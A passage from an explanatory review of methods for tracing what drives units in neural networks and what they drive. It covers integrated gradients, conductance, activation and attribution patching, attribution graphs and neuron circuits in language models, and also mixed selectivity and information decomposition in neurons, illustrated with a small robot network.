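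Workspace-like features never make up more than about 15 per cent of a layer's dictionary, so even in the richest layer at least about 85 per cent of features are of other kinds. The exact share depends on the cut-offs, including the 10 per cent rule, but a page-number detector would not count as a representation of an abstract idea under any reasonable cut-offs.

Attention heads in the same layers also differ. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used the weights to pick out the 1 per cent of workspace heads that seemed best at copying lens vectors from one position to another. When they switched these heads off, 67 per cent of the lens's top 25 tokens remained in the most affected layers, compared with 86 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for the random heads.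 The chosen heads have a specific role in moving workspace content between positions, which most other heads in those layers evidently do not have.

This variety arises partly because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added. A feature that an SAE finds at layer 20 may have been computed at layer 2 and be used only at a much later layer, so finding a feature at a layer doesn't show that the layer computes or uses it.

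Depth still affects how likely a neuron is to have a sensory or motor role, as the output scores in Gemma show. But it can't help distinguish the roles in the smallest SoLU model, which has only one layer, so every neuron is in both the first and the last layer. One of its neurons fires on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The neuron raises the logits of tokens that look like more base64 and lowers those of common English words. Elhage and colleagues established that it has both a sensory and a motor role from the texts that activate it and from its output weights.

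## Tracing what drives a unit and what the unit drives

In a one-layer model, a neuron's output weights and the texts that activate it are nearly enough to describe its role. In a deeper model, a unit depends on many earlier components and affects the output through many later ones, so researchers use attribution methods to separate these influences. Backward attribution helps describe a unit's sensory role by dividing its activity into shares credited to its inputs. Forward attribution helps describe its motor role by calculating how much of the output is due to the unit.

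### A network with three hidden units

A very small network is enough to show how these methods work and where they disagree. Suppose a robot senses light, $L$, and contact, $C$, and turns with strength $T$. It has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(L), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(L + C - 1), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(C), \qquad T = 2h_2 + h_3$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

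| $L$ | $C$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Unit $h_1$ detects light perfectly, but $T$ doesn't depend on it, so it has a sensory role and no motor role. Unit $h_3$ detects contact and makes the robot turn. Unit $h_2$ activates only when light and contact occur together. It looks mixed in both senses, since it combines two inputs and drives the output.

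### Dividing a unit's activity among its inputs

The simplest attribution method is gradient times activation. The gradient is the slope of the output $F$ with respect to a unit's activity $y$, and multiplying it by the activity gives the unit's score:

$$y \times \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}$$

At (1,1), where light and contact are both present, this gives scores of 0 for $h_1$, 2 for $h_2$ and 1 for $h_3$. They add up to 3, the value of $T$, because $T$ is just a weighted sum of the hidden units.

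Working backwards from $h_2$ to the inputs works less well. At (1,1), the slope of $h_2$ is 1 with respect to each input, so light and contact each get a score of 1. These scores add up to 2, twice the value of $h_2$, because the method ignores the −1 inside the ReLU.

Gradients can also greatly understate an input's contribution where the function has levelled off. The function $1 - e^{-5x}$ rises from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that gradient times input would therefore give $x$ almost no credit, although $x$ is responsible for the entire rise.

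Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The researcher picks a baseline $x'$ to stand for the absence of the input, such as a black image. The method then averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

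The shares always add up to the difference the input makes, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

To apply this to $h_2$, let $F$ be the activity of $h_2$ and let the baseline be (0,0), with neither light nor contact. Along the line to (1,1), both inputs equal $\alpha$, so $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The unit is inactive on the first half of the line, and on the second half its slope with respect to each input is 1. The average slope is 1/2, so light and contact each get half the credit for $h_2$'s activity of 1.

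Now suppose the baseline is (1,0), with the light already on. Light does not change along the line, so $L - L' = 0$, its share is zero, and contact gets all the credit. Light gets all the credit if the baseline is (0,1) instead.

All three answers are correct, but to different questions. We use the first baseline to explain why $h_2$ is active when it would be silent in the dark with nothing touching the robot, and the second to explain what makes the difference once there is light. The second may be more natural for a robot that works only in daylight, and it makes $h_2$ look like a plain contact detector. Whether $h_2$ counts as "mixed", in the sense of combining sources, therefore depends partly on the baseline.

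The path also matters. If the researcher starts at (0,0) but switches on the light before adding contact, contact again gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same part.

The Shapley–Shubik method from economics averages over several paths, switching the inputs on one at a time in every possible order. For $h_2$ it also gives each input half the credit. But the two methods give different results for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1,3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Information-theoretic methods avoid relying on a single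 path by studying a unit over a whole set of inputs, though they have problems of their own.

### Conductance

Integrated gradients originally applied to a network's inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to hidden units with a measure called conductance, which is the part of an input's credit that passes through a given unit $y$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}_{i}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

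Both slopes are taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The first describes how the unit affects the output, and the second how the input affects the unit. Summing over the inputs gives the unit's total conductance.

In the robot network, the slope of $T$ with respect to $h_2$ is always 2. With (0,0) as the baseline, light and contact each contribute 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the total for $h_2$ is 2. The table gives the results at (1,1) for each baseline.

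| Baseline | Credit for $h_2$'s activity | Conductance of $h_1$ | Conductance of $h_2$ | Conductance of $h_3$ | Change in $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Half light, half contact | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (1,0) | All contact | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (0,1) | All light | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Conductance satisfies completeness, so the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the output from its baseline value. Forward credit also depends on the baseline. If contact is already present in the baseline, $h_3$ has a conductance of zero, even though it is active and adds 1 to $T$.

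Conductance is always zero for $h_1$, because $h_1$ does not affect $T$. It would also be zero for a unit that affected the output but never changed with the input, so a unit needs some of both roles to have a conductance above zero. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), which applies the method to a model that ranks texts for a search engine, likewise treats neurons as unimportant if they react while the output stays the same. This makes sense for explaining the output, but it gives a perfect detector with no effect the same conductance as a unit that does nothing.

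The original method was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that total conductance can be calculated from the unit's own changes along the path, without tracing each input separately:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

For $h_2$, this is 2 × 2 over the second half of the line, which again makes 2.

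Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier, with 100 photographs. Their units were filters, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each photograph, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded how far the score for the predicted label fell. This drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.07 with raw activity. Removing an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters was enough to change the label.

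Gradient times activation did even better, with a correlation of 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as an artefact, because removing a single filter is much like measuring a gradient in one large step. They also tested each measure on its own top ten filters, so the correlations are not strictly comparable. Still, someone who wants to know the effect of removing a single filter might reasonably prefer gradient times activation. Conductance is more useful for accounting for the whole change from a black image to the photograph.

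The effect of ablating a unit can depend on the input, so testing one input is not enough. In the robot network, setting $h_2$ to zero at (1,1) lowers $T$ from 3 to 1. At (1,0), it changes nothing, because $h_2$ is already zero. A researcher who tested the robot only in the light, with nothing touching it, would wrongly conclude that $h_2$ has no motor role. In larger networks, later components may also compensate for the missing unit, making its role look smaller than it is.

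An attribution score measures a unit's contribution to one result for a given input and baseline, so it does not establish what the unit does on all inputs.

### Activation patching and its shortcut

In language models, researchers often replace the baseline with a second prompt and use activation patching, which copies a unit's activity from one run into the other. If $n$ is the unit, $x$ the first prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the second and $F$ the output score, the effect is

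$$I(n) = F\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(\tilde{x})\big) - F(x)$$

The arrow means the unit gets its value from the second prompt while the rest of the model runs as usual. The choice of second prompt matters for the same reason the choice of baseline does. Swapping "The parents" for "The parent" can reveal units that carry grammatical number, but not units that respond to the presence of a noun, because both prompts contain one.

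Patching every unit takes a separate run for each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activities in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. It assumes that the slope at the original activity holds all the way to the new one:

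$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(\tilde{x}) - n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial n}$$

In the robot network, this estimate is exact for $h_2$, because $T$ is a weighted sum of the hidden units. It can be wrong for the value inside the ReLU, $u_2 = L + C - 1$. At (0,0), $u_2$ is −1, where the ReLU is flat, so the slope and the estimate are both zero. But patching in the value from (1,1), which is 1, raises $T$ from 0 to 2. At (1,1), changing $u_2$ from 1 to −1 lowers $T$ by 2, while the estimate is a fall of 4. The estimate for the same component can therefore be zero or twice the real effect, depending on the starting input.

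Both kinds of error occur in real models. Kramár and colleagues found many cases in which attribution patching missed attention queries and keys with large effects, because the slope of an attention weight is nearly zero when the weight is close to 0 or 1. To fix this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the approximation only for later steps.

Kramár and colleagues also describe how the estimate can fail when a unit's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit directly raises the output by 1.00 and indirectly lowers it by 0.95, so the true effect is 0.05. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5 per cent too large, the total comes out at 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. To reduce this problem, they repeat the calculation, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the sizes of the results. In two of the three clearest cases that this corrected,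 the direct effect was much larger than the total effect, as the explanation predicts. The third unit had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares attribution patching's estimates with the results of real patching for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Attribution patching can still help researchers choose which components to test with real patching, but its scores should not be treated as measured effects.

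*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimated effects with true effects in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread between the smallest and largest true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

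Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding a term for curvature. If $\delta$ is the change in activity and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the new estimate is

$$\hat{I}(n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Applying the correction in five small steps lowered the error from 18 to 3 per cent when GPT-2 had to choose between two names in a sentence. For factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the error only from 53 to 49 per cent. A single-step correction would not change the estimate for the value inside the robot network's ReLU, because the second derivative there is zero everywhere except at the bend. Five steps would help because the method recalculates the slope at each one. For the change in $u_2$ from −1 to 1, they would raise the estimate from 0 to 1.6, against a true effect of 2.

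With enough steps, integrated gradients along the line from the old activity to the new one should exactly equal the true patching effect. With ten steps, the error was still 64 per cent on factual questions in Pythia-410M. Either the output changes very abruptly along that line, or the comparison has some other problem.

Zhang and Wang's correction removed 56 to 67 per cent of the error for neurons patched before their own nonlinear function, but only 2 to 7 per cent for neurons patched after it. This suggests that a neuron's own nonlinearity matters a good deal, as it does in the robot network, although Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network rather than to the one next to the patched value.

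### Attribution graphs over learned features

Patching estimates how much a unit affects the output, but doesn't show which other units carry that effect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a way to trace the whole chain of units. The method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt, with an arrow wherever one feature contributes to another or to the output.

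Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder, unlike an SAE, uses its features to reproduce what the model's MLPs compute. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can help reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

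The replacement is imperfect. With the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half the test prompts. For each graph, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that make up the difference on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had in the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum:

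$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of a source feature, $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target over all direct paths, and $h_t$ is the target's input before its nonlinear function is applied. The sources also include token embeddings and error terms.

The share $A_{s\to t}$ is gradient times activation, which works here because the steps between features are linear. The implicit baseline is zero activity in every source. In the robot network at (1,1), $u_2$ would receive 1 from light, 1 from contact and −1 from the fixed offset. At (1,0), $h_2$ would not appear in the graph, because the graph includes only active features.

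Ameisen and colleagues gave the small model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed it with "DAG". The graph runs from features active on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote each word's first letter, to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues call features at the start of such chains input features and those at the end output features, and find both kinds easier to label than the features in between.

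To check the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of a group of features in the original model and measured the effect on other features. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the features for saying "DA", as expected from the graph. But reversing a feature is a stronger change than removing it, and the researchers chose the range of layers where the change most affected the output. The results are good evidence that the connections exist, but weaker evidence of how strong they normally are.

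In a broader test, the strength of influence between two features in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating one had on the other. The predictions were much less accurate many layers further on. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have also published replications and extensions of the method.

Freezing attention leaves a large gap in what the graph can explain. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows features that respond to option B and a motor feature for saying "B", but not how the model chose that option. That choice depends on which option the final position attends to, which is fixed in the graph. The word "National" in the acronym prompt appears to contribute little, perhaps because it too acts mainly through attention.

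This gap matters more for some tasks than for others. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports measurements in which freezing the attention weights preserved 90 per cent of the effect of patching a whole internal state. On tasks like the ones measured, a graph with frozen attention could still capture most of the effect, but on multiple-choice questions it misses the most important step.

Leaving out inactive features is also a problem because a model's answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names switch off features for being unable to answer. When the model answers a question about someone famous, the inactivity of these "unable to answer" features is part of the explanation, but the graph omits it unless the researcher already knows to look for it.

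### Circuits made of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues train new features because polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret, though they note that tracing neurons can also give useful results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether new features are necessary. They compared neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

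They had four sentence patterns and, for each one, 300 pairs of sentences for finding the important units and 40 more for testing them. The sentences in a pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They gave every unit an attribution score, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and set the rest to their average activity. Let $m$ be the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. Then

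$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{rest}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

The word in brackets shows which units keep their normal activity, and each $m$ is an average over the test sentences. Suppose the full model has a difference of 4, which falls to 0 when every unit is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the remaining units alone give 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. A low completeness score is good because it means the circuit leaves out little of importance. This measure is unrelated to the property of integrated gradients that is also called completeness.

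Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues made neurons competitive partly by using the hidden layer just before the second weight matrix, where the coordinates are neurons in the usual sense. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which favors computations that line up with single neurons.

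The other change was to use a different attribution method, RelP. It freezes the attention pattern, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinear function, then multiplies the gradient by the change in activity between the two sentences. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, $u$ and $v$, that both depend on the input. Gradient times input counts their product twice, as $uv + vu$, so RelP halves the gradient there to count it once. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

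With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, though the abstract gives a figure of about 100 for controlling the model's behaviour. Circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons with integrated gradients, but RelP eliminated this difference. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neurons also came close to SAE features.

In these figures, Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units. They ablate only MLP neurons in this test, so the attention heads still move information between positions. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons, because keeping just over 80 per cent of the effect took about 100,000 connections.

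In a circuit of 500 neurons for the "secretaries" pattern, the roles follow the expected order. Neurons at the subject and the word after it are mostly in the middle layers and tend to represent whether the noun is singular or plural. Those at "cars", where the model has to predict the verb, are mostly in the last layers and represent the number of the verb. One neuron in layer 19 appears at all three positions, with its highest score at the subject. It responds to plural subjects in English, so a sensory label fits it at the subject, but at "cars" it contributes to the choice of verb.

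Ameisen and colleagues had also compared their features with neurons, setting every neuron whose activity was below a threshold to zero, and the neurons did worse on every measure. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not report a simpler comparison that kept the gradient-based tracing and replaced the features with neurons. The two results also concern different questions. A small number of neurons may be enough to control the verb even if each one is hard to describe, and Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

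They also studied single neurons in questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling its activity between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The effect holds across many prompts and is specific enough to count as a motor role, at least for this type of question.

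### From one prompt to many

A feature that plays a clear part in one graph may be absent from the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" did so in only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders had more specialised features. A label such as "say 'during'" would correctly describe a feature's part in one graph but overstate how general its role is in the model.

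An alternative is to look at the connections themselves, which are the same for every prompt. The direct connection between two features depends only on the source's output vectors and the target's input vector. But because millions of features share one residual stream, two features that are never active together can have a strong connection by chance. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together. This makes more connections understandable, but it also makes some very weak connections look important.

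Two-digit addition avoids much of this difficulty because researchers can test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For "36+59", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one group of features to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digit. Like $h_2$, one feature in the second group requires two inputs together and also drives the output. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

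A feature like this is necessary because a single step can only add up its inputs and apply a threshold. If a feature responded to 1+4 and 2+3 in one step, it would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, so it could not detect every sum of 5 and nothing else. The model first needs features for particular combinations, which later features can bring together.

Ameisen and colleagues had looked only at examples of ordinary text when they mistook one feature for a general feature for sums ending in 5, based on the text that followed where it was active. They found the mistake by looking at the full set of sums, where the feature is active for 6 + 9 but not for 7 + 8, which also ends in 5.

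## Units that combine several sources of input

Researchers use the term "mixed" for units that combine their sources of input in quite different ways. Some, such as the addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, become active only when two inputs are present at once. Others add up their sources, so either source alone produces some activity. Still others respond to unrelated things.

### Sums, conjunctions and shared neurons

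Suppose a unit has two sources of input, A and B, each either absent (0) or present (1). The table shows the unit's activity if it adds the two with equal weights, if it detects their conjunction (both at once), and if the network uses it for two unrelated features in superposition.

| A | B | Sum | Conjunction | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
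| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2, but A and B hardly ever occur together |

To tell a sum from a conjunction, a researcher presents all four combinations and checks whether the response to A and B together is just the two separate responses added up. If $r_{10}$ is the response to A alone, $r_{01}$ the response to B alone, and so on, the interaction is

$$\Delta = r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00}$$

The interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the conjunction. Neuroscientists use the term nonlinear mixed selectivity for a response with a nonzero interaction. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes the usual statistical test, a significant interaction effect in an analysis of variance. The visuomovement cells of the frontal eye field respond to a target alone and to a saccade alone, so they can't be pure conjunctions, but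 some might still have a nonzero interaction.

The test can give different answers for the same unit. The robot's hidden unit $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(L + C - 1)$ is a conjunction detector when light and contact are each 0 or 1. But its values just before the ReLU are −1, 0, 0 and 1, so the interaction there is zero. The interaction also disappears if the researcher uses only strong stimuli. When light and contact are each 1 or 2, the unit's activity is 1, 2, 2 and 3. Conversely, a unit that squares the sum of its sources can respond to either source alone, yet its values of 0, 1, 1 and 4 give an interaction of 2. A significant interaction rules out simple addition on the scale measured, but it doesn't show that the unit is specialised for the combination.

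The superposition and sum columns have the same numbers, so this test can't distinguish superposition from a sum. The researcher has to look at the other neurons. Suppose a network stores three features, P, Q and R, in two neurons.

| Features present | $n_1$ | $n_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 |

Neuron $n_1$ responds to both P and R, and its activity alone can't distinguish them. Units in the next layer can recover all three features from the pair:

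$$P = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2), \qquad Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1), \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

If P and Q occur together, the neurons' activity is (1, 1) and the next layer wrongly detects R. The arrangement works only because that combination is rare. To detect superposition here, a researcher can hold $n_1$ at 1 and switch $n_2$ on and off. The next layer then alternates between detecting R and detecting P, so the effect of $n_1$ depends on $n_2$. If the next layer used only $n_1$, switching $n_2$ would make no difference.

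Whether a unit counts as mixed also depends on how the researcher describes its inputs. Some cells in the human hippocampus respond to pictures of one famous person, such as Jennifer Aniston. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* treats them as conjunction cells, which respond only to the combination of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use the same cells to illustrate neurons that respond to exactly one thing. Both descriptions fit the data, because the cells count as mixed only if hair colour and occupation are treated as separate inputs rather than as parts of a single input, the person.

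### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Researchers can also measure how much information each source provides about a unit's activity. Mutual information, $I(S;R)$, is the average amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $S$. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Here, $S$ is the unit's activity, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are its two sources of input.

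An older measure, co-information, adds the information from each source separately and subtracts the information from both together. According to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016), researchers traditionally took a positive value to indicate redundancy and a negative one to indicate synergy, as if a system could have only one of the two. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that it can have both. Their partial information decomposition has four parts:

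$$I(S;R_1,R_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Unq}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

$$I(S;R_1) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_1, \qquad I(S;R_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_2$$

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. Co-information equals redundancy minus synergy, so it can be zero even when both are large.

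An exclusive-or (XOR) gate is active when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the inputs are independent fair coin tosses, knowing one input leaves the output equally likely to be on or off, so each input alone provides 0 bits about the output. Both inputs together determine the output and provide 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

The AND gate outputs 1 in a quarter of cases, so the uncertainty about its output is 0.811 bits. Knowing both inputs removes all of it. If only one input is known, the output is certainly 0 when that input is 0, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that input is 1. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so each input alone provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

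These figures don't settle how much of the 0.311 bits is redundant, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Williams and Beer add a definition of redundancy. For each value $s$ of the output, they calculate how much each source says about that value, keep the smaller amount, and average:

$$I(S{=}s;R_i) = \sum_r p(r\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid r)}{p(s)}, \qquad \mathrm{Red} = \sum_s p(s)\,\min_i I(S{=}s;R_i)$$

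For AND, each input provides 1 bit about an output of 1 and 0.082 bits about an output of 0. Both inputs provide the same amount about each output value, so the minimum is that amount, and the redundancy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits. Neither input provides unique information, so the synergy is the total information minus the redundancy, or 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

It seems odd that two independent coin tosses should provide the same information. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) attributes any such redundancy only to how the output depends on the inputs. If we instead assume that independent sources share no information, AND has 0.311 bits of unique information from each input and 0.189 bits of synergy. Any redundancy between 0 and 0.311 bits fits the three equations, and the synergy rises with it from 0.189 to 0.5 bits.

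*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture redundancy and proposes a geometric one instead. For example, a unit with activity A + 2B takes a different value for each of the four combinations of A and B. A determines one bit of the activity and B determines the other, so the natural answer is that each provides 1 bit of unique information. Williams and Beer's formula instead gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, because it compares how much information A and B provide and ignores what that information is about.

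The table applies the formula to four units. The last column gives the synergy if independent sources have no redundancy.

| Unit | Bits from one source | Bits from both | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy with no redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| A + B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A + 2B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The plain sum A + B has more synergy than AND in both columns, though its interaction is zero. This is because a total of 1 could come from either source, and knowing one source doesn't determine the total. Synergy therefore doesn't show that a unit detects a conjunction, and researchers looking for conjunctions should use the interaction test.

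The shares also depend on how often each input occurs, much as credit from integrated gradients depends on the baseline. Suppose the robot is touching something 90 per cent of the time and light is still present half the time. Light alone then provides 0.758 of the 0.993 bits about $h_2$, and contact alone 0.093. The unit still computes the same function, but in this environment it looks almost like a light detector.

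### Why a brain might use conjunctions

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, argue that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, combine several variables nonlinearly. They argue that this mixing lets downstream neurons produce a wider range of responses than they could if each prefrontal neuron responded to only one variable.

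The argument concerns a linear readout, a neuron that fires if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has to fire when exactly one of A and B is present, and its inputs are one neuron for A and one for B. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and a threshold $\theta$, it must satisfy

$$w_A > \theta, \qquad w_B > \theta, \qquad w_A + w_B \le \theta, \qquad 0 \le \theta$$

The first two conditions imply that $w_A + w_B$ is greater than $2\theta$, which is at least $\theta$, so they contradict the third. No choice of weights will work. Adding a neuron that responds to 2A + B doesn't help either, because the readout could already form that sum itself. But if the brain adds a neuron for the conjunction, AB, the readout can use

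$$A + B - 2AB$$

which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four combinations. There are 16 ways to divide four combinations into "fire" and "don't fire". A linear readout can produce 14 of them from A and B alone, and all 16 once it has the conjunction.

The activity patterns for the four combinations lie in a plane when the neurons are linear, and adding a response to the conjunction moves one pattern out of that plane. The advantage grows quickly with more conditions, since ten conditions can be divided in 1,024 ways. When activity patterns spread over many dimensions, a readout can learn more of these divisions without any change to the neurons that provide its input.

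Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. They found that neurons responded to diverse nonlinear mixtures of the task's variables, which gave the population a high-dimensional code. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes. This fits the idea that the monkeys needed those dimensions to do the task, but a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the drop in dimensions.

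Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, propose a second advantage: conjunctions help unreliable neurons to transmit information reliably. For example, if one neuron signals whether A is present and another signals whether B is, a single misfiring neuron turns one valid message into another. With four neurons, one for each combination, any two valid messages differ in two neurons, so a single failure produces a pattern that matches no message. However, this scheme needs more neurons. Ten yes-or-no variables would require 1,024 neurons, one for each combination, instead of ten.

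It is less clear how much nonlinear mixing brains contain. Johnston and colleagues describe features as almost always nonlinearly mixed to some degree. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only a limited amount in the prefrontal and parietal areas, with more in the prefrontal. Both findings can be right, since nonlinear interactions may be common but small. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, write that neuroscientists accept the advantages of nonlinear mixing but have not settled how to design experiments that test for it.

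### Populations without cell classes

If every neuron mixes the variables in its own proportions, neurons may not fall into distinct classes. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, tested this in the posterior parietal cortex of rats. A rat heard clicks, saw flashes or received both for one second. It judged whether the events came at a high or low rate and reported its decision by moving to one of two ports. The researchers could measure how much each neuron's firing depended on the upcoming choice and how much on the modality (sound or light).

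*The role of posterior parietal cortex in multisensory decision-making* (Raposo, 2015) reports that shortly before the movement, about 36 per cent of neurons significantly preferred one choice on sound trials and 37 per cent did on light trials. About 34 per cent preferred one modality. Most neurons mixed choice and modality. One of them fired at the same rate for fast flashes and slow clicks, so a downstream cell that received only its signal could not have distinguished them. The strength of a neuron's preference for a choice was unrelated to its preference for a modality (a correlation of 0.07 in 268 neurons).

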